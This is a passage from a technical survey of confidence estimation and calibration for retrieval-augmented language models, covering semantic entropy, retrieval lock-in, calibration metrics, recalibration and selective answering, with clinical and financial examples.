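A simpler score is the share of samples that agree with the most common answer, which is 70% here. This score ignores how the other answers are spread. If the other three answers all differed from one another, agreement would still be 70%, but the semantic entropy would rise to 0.94. Other methods skip the sorting and use the similarity of each pair of answers, which allows for partial agreement.

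The grouping step can separate compatible answers when some give more detail than others. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The method put them in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer. Clinical answers would often have this problem, since "not below 30" and "not below 30, and do not start below 45" don't entail each other.

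Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for ordinary predictive entropy. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random scores would give 0.5. But the researchers left out the passages that came with some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes when given them. The result therefore applies to answers drawn from what the models learned in training, and it can't be assumed to hold for RAG.

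### When every sample repeats the same mistake

Semantic entropy is designed to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so another attempt might produce a different answer. They say it does not help when a model is consistently wrong. Retrieval adds a new cause of consistent errors.

Suppose a patient has an eGFR of 50, which the current metformin label allows, but a blood creatinine above the old limit. The search returns only the old label. The software samples ten answers, and all ten say that the patient can't take the drug. They form one group with a share of 1, so the semantic entropy is $-1 \ln 1 = 0$ and the agreement is 100%. Both scores are the best possible, but the answer is wrong. A hundred more samples would not help, because each would be based on the same passage.

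Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, calls this retrieval-state lock-in. The probability of an answer $r$ to a question $q$ depends on which set of passages $c$ the search returns:

$$p(r \mid q) = \sum_{c} p(r \mid q, c)\, p(c \mid q)$$

If the search nearly always returns the same set, only one term in the sum matters, and resampling varies the model's wording but not its evidence. In one example, the question was which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an Egyptian monument. The right answer is Seti I, but the search returned material on Ramesses II, who has a temple nearby, and all five samples named him.

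Among wrong answers, Julka found no disagreement across five samples in 59% of cases with ordinary dense search and 42% with a system that searches a knowledge graph. These figures are upper limits on lock-in, since a model can also repeat a mistake it learned in training. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested that case on questions about common misconceptions, without retrieval, and semantic entropy scored only 0.58 (on the same scale as AUROC).

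One response is to check the answer against the passages as well. If $n_E$ of $K$ passages entail the answer and $n_C$ contradict it, Julka's evidence score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{n_E - n_C}{K}\right)$$

which runs from 0 (all support it) to 1 (all contradict it). In the Osireion case, this check raised the alarm. It had almost no correlation with disagreement among samples (0.03), so it adds information that sampling lacks. It would not have helped with the metformin question, though, because the only passage retrieved supports the wrong answer.

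### Stated confidence and trained predictors

The cheapest way to get a confidence score is to prompt the model to give a percentage, or a phrase such as "fairly certain", along with its answer. This works with any model and adds only a few tokens. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) report in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that models tend to give high, round numbers, and that the result depends on the wording of the request. The model generates the number as text, like the rest of the answer, so it need not reflect how the model reached the answer. The number can also shift with what the user seems to want, so a doctor who writes "I'd like to keep him on metformin" might get a higher figure for the same advice.

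Trained predictors use signals that don't appear in the text. While a model processes text, it produces hidden states, which are long lists of numbers that later layers use. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers, usually from answers already marked right or wrong. On the misconceptions where semantic entropy scored 0.58, probes scored between 0.77 and 0.92. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains its classifier to predict semantic entropy rather than correctness, so it doesn't need to sample ten answers each time. Even a perfect prediction of semantic entropy would be zero if all ten answers contained the same mistake.

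Probes need access to the model's internals, and they can fail on unfamiliar material. Farquhar and colleagues found that a classifier trained on hidden states did worse on question sets unlike its training data. A hospital that trained a probe on questions about diabetes would have to test it again before using it on questions about cancer.

Other predictors learn from token probabilities. For questions about images, Binz, Soudani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation*, kept the answer fixed and recalculated its token probabilities without the image, without the retrieved text, and without both. They then trained a small model on these three sets of probabilities and the original set to predict whether an answer was correct. Its average AUROC was 0.88 on data like its training data, but results were mixed when the answers came from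 a different model.

| Method | What the score measures | Access needed | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | How likely the model was to write this answer | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Predictive entropy | Spread over different wordings | Token probabilities | Several more answers |
| Semantic entropy | Spread over different meanings | Text alone is enough | Several more answers, plus comparisons |
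| Agreement | Share of samples with the same answer | Text | Several more answers |
| P(True) | Probability of "True" when the model judges its answer | Token probabilities | At least one short run |
| Stated confidence | The number or phrase the model writes | Text | A few tokens |
| Probe | A classifier's prediction from hidden states | Hidden states | Almost none, after training on examples |

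None of these scores is a calibrated probability by default. Conformal prediction, which turns a score into a statistical guarantee, also requires a set of checked answers.

### Varying the search as well as the answer

Some systems search several times, using what they find to decide what to search for next. A covenant check could work this way, with one search for the ceiling and another for the borrower's debt and earnings. An error in an early search affects everything after it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi, 2026) presents a method for these systems called Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning Consistency (R2C), which deliberately disturbs the process and measures whether the answer stays the same.

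R2C first records the system's normal run, a series of steps that each contain some reasoning and a search query. It then makes several new runs, each with one randomly chosen change:

- Query paraphrasing keeps the reasoning at a random step but rewords the search, which may bring back different documents.
- Critical rethinking inserts a step that treats the earlier results as unhelpful or misleading, and searches again on that basis.
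- Answer validation goes to the end of the run, summarises the documents, and has the model check whether they support the answer and whether it addresses the question. If the answer fails, the system starts a new line of reasoning.

After the change, the system carries on as usual to a new answer $r^b$. With $B$ new runs, the confidence in the original answer $r$ is the share that match it:

$$C(x, r) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}[r^b \equiv r]$$

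This score still measures agreement among sampled answers, but the samples now draw on different evidence. If a reworded query made the analyst's system retrieve the interest-rate table and answer with a different ceiling, the score would fall.

Soudani and colleagues tested R2C with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model in five search systems, using 500 questions from each of three question sets. R2C had an average AUROC of 0.82 and was the best method in 14 of the 15 combinations of system and question set. P(True) averaged 0.77, plain agreement among runs started from scratch averaged 0.74, and semantic entropy averaged 0.58. Predictive entropy averaged 0.49, which is no better than chance. R2C also scored highest with two other models. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 0.83, compared with 0.74 for the next best method.

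The variety of evidence probably explains much of R2C's gain. R2C retrieved about 25 different documents per question, compared with 15 for plain agreement. A method that kept the documents and regenerated only the final step used about 6 and scored 0.71. Variety can't be the whole explanation, since P(True) came second using the same samples as plain agreement. R2C with three new runs also matched the other methods of this type with ten, generating about 700 tokens instead of 1,700.

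These tests used only general-knowledge questions with short answers, such as a name. R2C is also limited to the evidence in the collection it searches. If a hospital's collection holds only the old metformin label, every reworded search will find it, and the score will be 100%.

### Uncertainty word by word in clinical text

A clinical document may be accurate except for one drug name or number. Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026), in *Reverse Probing*, score each token in discharge summaries, which tell patients what happened in hospital and what to do next. Their method does not generate anything. It takes an existing summary and runs it through a language model twice, once after the hospital's record of the stay and once without it. For each token $t_i$, one of the resulting measurements is

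$$\text{PMI}_i = \log p(t_i \mid \text{record}, t_{<i}) - \log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

Applying the leave-one-out idea to the whole record measures how much the record changes the likelihood of each token. A large positive value means that the record made the token much more likely. Attention weights, hidden states, medical vocabulary and the scores of neighbouring tokens bring the total to as many as 454 measurements per token for the smaller models and 886 for the largest. A classifier learns from these measurements to identify tokens in statements that the record does not support.

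The data consisted of 100 summaries written by doctors and 100 written by a language model, in which two medical experts had marked the unsupported statements. These statements made up 7.3% of tokens in the doctors' summaries and 2.1% in the model's. When unsupported tokens are this rare, AUROC can be high even if most flagged tokens are actually supported, so the main measure was AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing gives an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of unsupported tokens.

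| Summaries | Model that read them | Reverse Probing | Best of eight other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by doctors | Mistral 7B | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Written by doctors | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Written by a model | Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Written by a model | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Reverse Probing processed 100 summaries in under 20 minutes, while semantic entropy took seven to eight hours. The comparison favours Reverse Probing because it trained on the experts' labels, which methods such as semantic entropy don't use. The other methods also had to be adapted to text that already existed. For semantic entropy, the researchers had the model explain each sentence ten times and measured how much the explanations differed. Reverse Probing's lead nearly disappears in the last row, which shows the setting closest to a hospital using a large model to check machine-written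 summaries.

The labels also mark whether a statement is grounded in the record, so the classifier learns to flag anything a doctor adds that isn't in the record, even if it is true. Xiao and colleagues tested the method only on discharge summaries from one hospital, so it would need new labelled examples before a hospital relied on it for radiology reports.

### Confidence in an answer and in a claim

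A single confidence score suits a question with a short answer but is much less useful for a discharge summary or a credit report. For example, a credit report might make twenty independent claims, of which nineteen are each 99% likely to be right and one, the borrower's debt, is 40% likely. An analyst given the average, 96%, might accept the whole report, while an analyst given the probability that every claim is right, 33%, might discard it. The analyst needs to know that the debt figure is doubtful and the other claims are probably right.

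Claim-level methods first split the text into claims, as citation checkers do. The model can then write a confidence score for each claim, and *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to do this as it generates the text. Software can also compute a claim's score by multiplying the probabilities of only the tokens that express it.

Sampling is harder to adapt to reports, because a second version may cover different subjects whether or not the first was right. Farquhar and colleagues therefore turn each claim into questions that it would answer. For the claim that the ceiling is 5.25, a question might be "What is the debt ceiling in December?" The model answers each question three more times, and the claim's score is the average semantic entropy over its questions. On 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4, this method did better than asking the model directly whether each claim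 was true.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) instead compares the claim with 25 fresh versions of the whole text. Each version supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it, and the score is the entropy over those three outcomes. If all 25 versions contradict the claim, the entropy is zero, the same as if they had all supported it.

For RAG, a claim's score should also take account of the passages. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, treat claims differently depending on whether the passages support them. Their method, FRANQ, uses the rule

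$$P(\text{true}) = P(G)\,P(\text{true} \mid G) + \bigl(1 - P(G)\bigr)\,P(\text{true} \mid \text{not } G)$$

where $G$ means that the claim is grounded. A classifier estimates $P(G)$. For long answers, the second factor comes from the claim's token probabilities with the passages in the prompt, and the last from its token probabilities without them, since an ungrounded claim presumably came from parametric knowledge. Take the unsupported claim that the metformin dose should be halved below an eGFR of 45. With invented values of 0.1 for $P(G)$, 0.9 if grounded and 0.4 if not, the result is $0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45$. A pure support check would give it 0.1.

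A version of FRANQ had the highest AUPRC on long answers from three of four small models, but only at 0.14 to 0.17, so it would be hard to catch most false claims without many false alarms. The evidence for combining signals is stronger when the documents are wrong. In a test with short answers, Fadeeva and colleagues inserted plausible errors into half the passages. Discarding the answers with the least support from the passages worked no better than discarding answers at random. FRANQ still helped once the researchers switched its estimate for grounded claims to the model's probability without the passages.

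An earlier sentence in the model's answer can distort a claim's confidence score, just as it can distort an attribution score. If the model has written that the ceiling is 5.00 when it is actually 5.25, its conclusion that a ratio of 5.1 is a breach can have a token probability close to 1, because the conclusion follows from the mistaken ceiling. Any low score will be on the ceiling figure, so an analyst who checks only the conclusion's score will miss it.

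## Whether confidence scores track correctness when documents are retrieved

To test a confidence score, researchers run the system on questions with known answers, mark each response right or wrong, and compare the marks with the scores. They mostly report expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Calibration and ranking

ECE measures how far confidence is from accuracy. The researchers sort $N$ answers into $M$ bins by score, usually ten bins of equal width, and compute

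$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average score. Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 answers at 60%, of which 60 are right. The gap is 0.20 in one bin and zero in the other, and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is $0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.10$.

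AUROC uses only the order of the scores. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer from these 200, the right answer has the higher score 31% of the time and ties 49% of the time. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.55, only a little better than chance.

If the system had instead given all 200 answers a score of 65%, its overall accuracy, the ECE would be zero and the AUROC 0.5. If it had given every right answer 99% and every wrong answer 98%, the AUROC would be a perfect 1, but the ECE would be 0.34. An analyst looking at a single answer marked 90% needs good calibration, whereas good ranking is what a hospital needs if it sends the answers with the lowest confidence scores to a pharmacist.

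A system can also have a low ECE because errors in its confidence scores cancel out. Suppose it gives every answer 90% confidence, and is right on 100% of dose questions and 80% of drug interaction questions. If there are equal numbers of each, its ECE is zero. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects both calibration and ranking.

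### How uncertainty should respond to a passage

Soudani and colleagues (2025) set out five conditions, or axioms, for how an uncertainty score should change when retrieved passages are added to the prompt, based on how the model's answer with the passages compares to its answer without them.

| The answer | The passages | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Support it | Fall |
| Stays the same | Contradict it | Rise |
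| Stays the same | Are irrelevant | Stay about the same |
| Changes | Contradict the old answer and support the new one | Be lower for the new answer |
| Changes | Support the old answer and contradict the new one | Be higher for the new answer |

The conditions assume that the passages are true and do not contradict one another, but a hospital's collection may break both assumptions. If a model has learned the current metformin rule but switches to the old one after reading only the superseded label, the conditions require it to become more confident.

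Soudani and colleagues tested seven methods on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, including predictive entropy, semantic entropy and three scores based on the similarity of sampled answers. Uncertainty generally fell when the passages supported the answer, as it should, but it usually also fell when they contradicted the answer. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, when Llama 2 gave the same wrong answer with and without passages from a keyword search, its average semantic entropy was 4.16 without them and 3.55 with them. Results for irrelevant passages were mixed, and no method met all five of the study's conditions.

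The main test used the answer key as a proxy for what the passages said, so a wrong answer counted as contradicted by the passages, whatever they contained. It most directly shows that retrieval lowers uncertainty about wrong answers too. A second version used a classifier to compare the answers with the passages, and the same two conditions failed.

Adding text tended to lower uncertainty whether or not the text was relevant. For Mistral on PopQA, one measure of disagreement among sampled answers fell from 0.48 without documents to 0.05 with deliberately irrelevant documents and 0.03 with the right document.

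The proposed correction multiplies the uncertainty $U$ by a factor that depends on support from the passages:

$$U_{\text{cal}} = (k_4 - \alpha)\,U, \qquad \alpha = k_1 E(r_1, r_2) + k_2 R(c, r_1) + k_3 R(c, r_2)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the answers without and with the passages $c$. $E$ measures whether the two answers agree and $R$ measures how well the passages support an answer, both from 0 to 1. Soudani and colleagues chose the weights using 300 labelled questions from each question set. Their best version used 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 for $k_1$ to $k_3$, and 1.20 for $k_4$. If the answer stays the same and the passages fully support it, $\alpha$ is 1 and the uncertainty falls to a fifth of its original value. If the answer stays the same but the passages give it no support, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and the uncertainty grows by 15%.

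With this correction, the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama 2 rose from 0.67 to 0.76, from 0.73 to 0.80 and from 0.64 to 0.72 on the three question sets. The gain comes mainly from adding a support check, since $k_3$ carries nearly all the weight. On the first set, semantic entropy rose as required for unchanged wrong answers in only 34% of cases before the correction and 33% after. The correction would make the superseded metformin label more dangerous, because it fully supports the wrong answer.

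### What bad passages do to confidence

*NOVA* measured the stated confidence of four open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, as they answered general-knowledge questions using Wikipedia passages. The average ECE over four question sets was between 0.41 and 0.58, depending on the model and the search method. Average AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.68.

All four models had higher average ECEs without retrieved passages (0.54 to 0.68), so retrieval did not cause most of this error. Part of the improvement with retrieval may reflect better accuracy, because a model that nearly always reports high confidence gets a lower ECE when more of its answers are right.

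Controlled tests then separated the effects of correct and bad passages. Each model received one correct passage alone, one correct passage with two bad ones written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, or only bad passages. The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1 8B, with ranges where the result depended on the position of the correct passage.

| Passages in the prompt | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One correct | 0.09 | 0.68 |
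| One correct, two related but insufficient | 0.14–0.15 | 0.57–0.59 |
| One correct, two irrelevant | 0.16 | 0.53–0.56 |
| One correct, two contradictory | 0.45–0.53 | 0.43–0.60 |
| Related only | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Irrelevant only | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Contradictory only | 0.78 | 0.42 |

Contradictory passages did by far the most damage. Adding them to the correct passage made many more answers wrong but left average confidence about the same. Related and irrelevant passages raised average confidence without adding useful information. The test with contradictory passages was severe because it included two false passages and only one true one.

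Medical questions show the same pattern. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) tested six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 920 yes-or-no health questions. Each question came with one web page that supported the right answer and one that contradicted it. The confidence score was the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer.

| Documents in the prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
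|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 0.151 | 0.67 |
| Correct only | 92% | 0.057 | 0.81 |
| Incorrect only | 43% | 0.456 | 0.48 |
| Both, correct first | 83% | 0.084 | 0.75 |
| Both, incorrect first | 71% | 0.168 | 0.65 |

When the models saw only the incorrect page, they were wrong more often than right, and their confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Reversing the order of the two pages changed 11% to 25% of answers, depending on the model. Adding the correct page before the incorrect one made four of the six models more certain, although their evidence now conflicted. Han and colleagues conclude that certainty often reflects which document dominates rather than whether the documents disagree.

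Putting the best passage first does not reliably improve calibration. In the health test, Llama 3.1 8B had a lower ECE when the correct document came first, but in the NOVA test its ECE was lower when that document came last. The two studies used different prompts, questions and kinds of confidence score.

Searching can also raise confidence in answers that remain wrong. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared three versions of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that all three got wrong. On one question set, average stated confidence was 88% without search, 90% with search, and 95% after reinforcement learning had trained the model to search. On another, the figures were 86%, 91% and 97%. A tool for running code had the opposite effect on mathematics problems, lowering confidence in wrong answers from 97% to 87% on one test. Xuan and colleagues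 suggest that code returns definite feedback, whereas search returns noisy text that makes the model overconfident.

The effect of irrelevant documents on confidence depends on the model. In *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024) gave nine open models multiple-choice medical questions with supporting or irrelevant documents. Three irrelevant documents raised the average probability that Phi-3.5 assigned to its wrong answers from 0.51 to at least 0.80. For Llama 3.1 70B, they lowered it slightly, from 0.35 to 0.33. A hospital that changes its model therefore can't assume that the new one will respond to irrelevant documents in the same way.

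### Falling back on memory when sources conflict

NOVA also trains models to judge the passages before they answer. The model should ignore irrelevant passages and answer from its own knowledge when no passage helps or when the passages contradict one another. To make the training examples, the researchers had each model answer every question sixteen times. They kept responses that classified the passages correctly and followed the rules, then chose the one whose stated confidence best matched the outcome. This left 1,945 examples.

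Training lowered the average ECE across the four models from 0.41 to 0.30. The abstract gives the improvement as 10.9%, meaning percentage points. With passages from a real dense search, the ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.30. That is still above 0.25, a level the paper treats as unsatisfactory. Accuracy rose by one or two points for three models and fell by about five for Llama.

The rule for conflicting passages is the weak part. In the paper's example, the question is which planet an alien in *The Simpsons* comes from, and the search returns one correct passage and two false ones. Before training, the model gave one of the false answers at 80% confidence. After training, it detected the conflict, disregarded all three passages and answered "Xenon Prime" at 10% confidence. The low confidence was appropriate, but no passage mentioned Xenon Prime, and the first passage contained the right answer.

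When a guideline has been revised, the model's own knowledge may be the least reliable source, because it may still reflect the old version. For an amended loan agreement, a model relying on its own knowledge would probably have to guess the ceiling. NOVA acknowledges that a model's knowledge may be outdated, and presents its rule as a way to improve calibration, not as the best way to find the right answer.

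Choosing the newest document does not settle every conflict either. *ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) presents a question-answering system for ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome), a condition for which the major guidelines contradict each other on treatment. The system keeps a register of these disagreements and uses it when ranking the evidence. A sensible policy for clinical and financial documents would lower confidence when documents conflict, as NOVA's rule does, but would not replace the documents with memory. A system could prefer the version in force where one document supersedes another, and otherwise show both positions with their sources.

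### Larger models and harder questions

The controlled tests of bad passages used small models, and their error rates do not apply to larger ones. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured 15 commercial models without retrieval. GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.067, Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.069 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.086. These are far below the small models' figures in NOVA, though the questions were different. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model, had an ECE of 0.344. Newer models have since replaced the best ones tested, but calibration can clearly improve a great deal.

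Low average error can hide overconfidence on hard questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found commercial models overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, with some underconfidence on the easiest. In medical question answering, *When Confidence Fails* (2026) found GPT-5 slightly underconfident and GPT-4o overconfident. Prompts that signalled uncertainty did not meaningfully lower the confidence of any model tested. Models do respond to some cues about confidence. In *URAG* (2026), showing models false confidence figures lowered their accuracy.

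*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's confidence before retrieval on three sets of multiple-choice questions. AUROC was 0.78 on US medical licensing questions and 0.89 on a broader health and biology set, but 0.51 on specialist medical questions, where the model was right only 15% of the time. The specialist questions had ten options each, so guessing would score 10%. Many of the model's right answers were therefore probably luck, which no confidence score could predict.

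That explanation doesn't apply to the larger models in the same study. Five models with 229 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters answered 31% to 58% of the specialist questions correctly, but the AUROC of their stated confidence was only 0.41 to 0.61. Their AUROCs on the licensing questions ranged from 0.46 to 0.87 but are less informative. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, got 96% of 200 questions right, so its AUROC of 0.54 depends on eight wrong answers.

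Retrieval also helped most on these specialist questions, raising the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 11 points, compared with 2 points on the licensing questions. A system that searches only when its confidence is low would therefore skip many of the most useful searches. She and colleagues recommend always searching unless someone has validated the confidence scores in the same field.

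Results on financial questions are mostly poor, including for systems that search. *ICBCBench* (2026) tested research agents on such questions and found only six that met its standards for both accuracy and calibration. Several others had calibration errors above 80%, which means they were nearly always very confident and nearly always wrong. Their scores might still rank their few right answers highest, so calibration error can't establish the paper's interpretation that these scores have essentially no relation to correctness.

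Confidence scores are also poorly calibrated when models read from supplied documents. In *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026), five models that read images reported confidence above 80% on nearly nine in ten of their mistakes. Probes trained on the models' internal states improved calibration and cut that share by at least half, but they ranked answers no better than other methods. *Automated Analysis of Sustainability Reports* (2025) asked models to classify companies' activities under the EU's rules on green investment. Gemini 2.5 Flash had its worst expected calibration error (ECE), 0.684, when it received the full report. Llama 4's was about 0.40.

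None of these studies repeats NOVA's controlled test on a leading commercial model, so they don't show how much a contradictory passage would raise such a model's ECE. The problem probably affects these models too, at least for private or recent facts. A stronger model may detect that a drug rule looks out of date, but it has no independent way to detect that a bank has uploaded the wrong version of a contract.

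### Recalibrating on local cases

An operator can correct scores using its own marked answers. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists three common methods. Histogram binning replaces each score with the accuracy observed in its bin, so in the earlier example every 90% becomes 70% and every 60% stays as it is. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by one constant, $T$. Platt scaling fits a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$:

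$$p' = \sigma\bigl(a \cdot \text{logit}(p) + b\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ converts log-odds back to a probability. Temperature scaling is the special case $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$. A $T$ of 2.6 would correct 90% to 70% in the example, but would also turn the accurate 60% into 54%. Platt scaling can match both with $a = 0.25$ and $b = 0.31$.

All three recalibration methods would leave the example's AUROC at 0.55, because the 90% answers would still rank above the 60% answers. Recalibration can bring confidence scores closer to actual accuracy, but the operator needs a better signal to tell which of the 90% answers are wrong. Xuan and colleagues rewarded a search agent during training for both correct answers and accurate confidence, which reduced ECE by up to 68% and raised AUROC by up to 17% in relative terms.

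The marked cases have to resemble those the system will handle. They should be real questions from its users, answered by the same model with the same prompt and document collection, and should include failed searches. Someone has to judge whether each answer is right, not only whether the passages support it. Otherwise an answer based on the superseded metformin label would count as correct, and the system would learn to give such answers high confidence scores.

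Differences in number format can distort the measured accuracy of financial answers. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests models on questions about company filings, and its answer key often gives a decimal fraction where a model gives a percentage. This mismatch affected 58% to 61% of the answers that the study counted as correct. Marking 0.12 and 12% as different answers would make the system look far less accurate than it is, and recalibration would then push its confidence scores much too low.

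The number of cases needed depends on the precision required. If 70 of 100 answers in a bin are right, the true accuracy could easily be 9 points higher or lower. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 320 answers in that bin, so ten bins could need more than 3,000. Platt scaling needs fewer because it fits only two numbers to all the data. The operator should keep some marked answers out of the fitting to test the result. NOVA reports a margin on its ECE estimates of about 0.035 with 800 questions and 0.08 with 150.

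Recalibration can stop working when the mix of questions changes, even if the model doesn't. Suppose that when a hospital's model reports 90% confidence, it is right 80% of the time on routine questions and 50% of the time on specialist ones, and two thirds of the questions are routine. Overall accuracy is 70%, so recalibration changes the 90% score to 70%. If a new clinic opens and two thirds of the questions become specialist, answers with a score of 70% will be right only 60% of the time. Fitting a separate correction for each type of question would avoid this, but each type would need its own set of cases with checked answers.

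Changes to the documents can also make confidence scores less well calibrated. In tests by Han and colleagues, replacing a correct page with an incorrect one raised the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.057 to 0.456 with the same models and questions. A correction fitted when the documents were accurate would not account for this error. The risk is highest just after a guideline or contract changes, when the index may contain both the old and new versions and the operator has few graded answers based on the new one.

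She and colleagues tried five corrections on the specialist medical questions, including one that gives more weight to questions resembling the licensing exam. That method detected that the specialist questions were different, but not which of them the model would get wrong. The best AUROC after any correction was 0.507. Recalibration could still have made the scores match the model's average accuracy by giving every specialist answer about 15%. A doctor would then know not to rely on the model for such questions, but the score would not help find the few correct answers.

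## Declining to answer, and statistical guarantees

A confidence score can decide whether a system answers at all. In selective answering, the system answers when the score reaches a threshold $\tau$ and otherwise abstains, for example by sending the question to a pharmacist. *SURE-RAG* (2026) defines coverage as the share of questions that the system answers. If $A_\tau$ is the set of answered questions out of $N$, then

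$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{|A_\tau|}{N}, \qquad \text{error rate}(\tau) = \frac{\text{wrong answers in } A_\tau}{|A_\tau|}$$

Suppose a hospital marks a system's answers to 200 questions and finds 40 of them wrong. The table shows what two thresholds might do.

| Threshold | Questions answered | Coverage | Wrong answers given | Error rate | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 100% | 40 | 20% | 0 |
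| 0.7 | 150 | 75% | 18 | 12% | 28 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 40% | 4 | 5% | 84 |

Raising the confidence threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 leaves 70 more questions unanswered and prevents 14 errors. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than five times as much harm as an unanswered question, which is likely for a drug dose and less likely for background reading.

Recalibrating the scores does not improve this trade-off, which depends only on how well the scores rank the answers. If they ranked answers no better than chance, the error rate would stay near 20% at both thresholds.

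### Whether the passages contain an answer

A system can also abstain because the search did not find enough information. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a set of passages sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definitive answer. A covenant check, for example, needs the borrower's debt and earnings as well as the covenant clause. Contradictory passages are insufficient unless something in them settles which one applies. The old and new metformin labels would therefore be insufficient together if neither had a date. The old label alone would be sufficient, because the definition allows the passages to contain a wrong answer.

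The check needs only the question and the passages, so a system can run it on live questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases.

Joren and colleagues found that retrieval made models abstain less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without passages, but on only 18.6% with them. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share fell from 84.1% to 52%. Yet the strongest models they tested answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the passages were insufficient. Sometimes the model could answer without the passages or guessed correctly between two options, and sometimes the passages supplied the one fact it was missing. A rule of abstaining whenever the passages are insufficient would discard all these correct answers. A hospital might still want that rule, because a doctor could not cite a document that supports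 those answers.

The study proposed combining the two signals, the sufficiency label and the model's confidence in its own answer. A logistic regression used them to predict errors, and the system abstained when the predicted risk of error was high. At the same coverage, this raised Gemma 27B's accuracy on the questions it answered by more than 10% on one question set, in the range where accuracy was highest. It gave no benefit on another set, where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time. Training models to reply "I don't know" was less successful, because they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

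Instructions to abstain are unreliable too. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) told twelve open models with up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40% and 99% of the questions whose passages were insufficient. The two most cautious models also refused 18% and 27% of the questions that the passages did answer.

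Their alternative, RINSE, checks the passages before the model writes anything. It combines three signals: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model rates them as sufficient when taken together. In pairs of sufficient and insufficient examples, RINSE scored the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a frontier model given the question directly.

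The same study shows that a test of sufficiency can easily mislead. Counting how many of the question's words appear in the passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones 99.3% of the time, but only 57.3% of the time when people had written the unanswerable questions about the same passage. A hospital testing its own check should therefore include passages that are related to the question but don't answer it, such as the passage on contrast scans for a question about starting metformin.

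A sufficiency check can also be too strict. The judge in *S2G-RAG* (2026) had a false-positive rate of only 6.4%, but it rejected 31.6% of the sufficient sets. Such a mistake leads to one more search if the system responds by searching again, but leaves the question unanswered if the system abstains.

A model should sometimes answer one part of a question and decline another. For example, a doctor might ask for both the eGFR threshold and the reduced dose when the documents give only the threshold. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies such questions. It also cites a finding by Setiawan that telling small models to abstain works well when evidence is missing, but not when the evidence is misleading.

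### How conformal prediction works

A threshold that worked on past questions comes with no guarantee for future ones. Conformal prediction provides a guarantee by returning a set of possible answers, which is larger when the model is less certain. It works with any model and requires three things:

- calibration cases, which are questions with known answers, similar to those the system will face;
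- a nonconformity score $s(x, y)$, which is higher when answer $y$ fits the model's output for question $x$ less well, such as one minus the probability the model gives to $y$;
- a target error rate $\alpha$.

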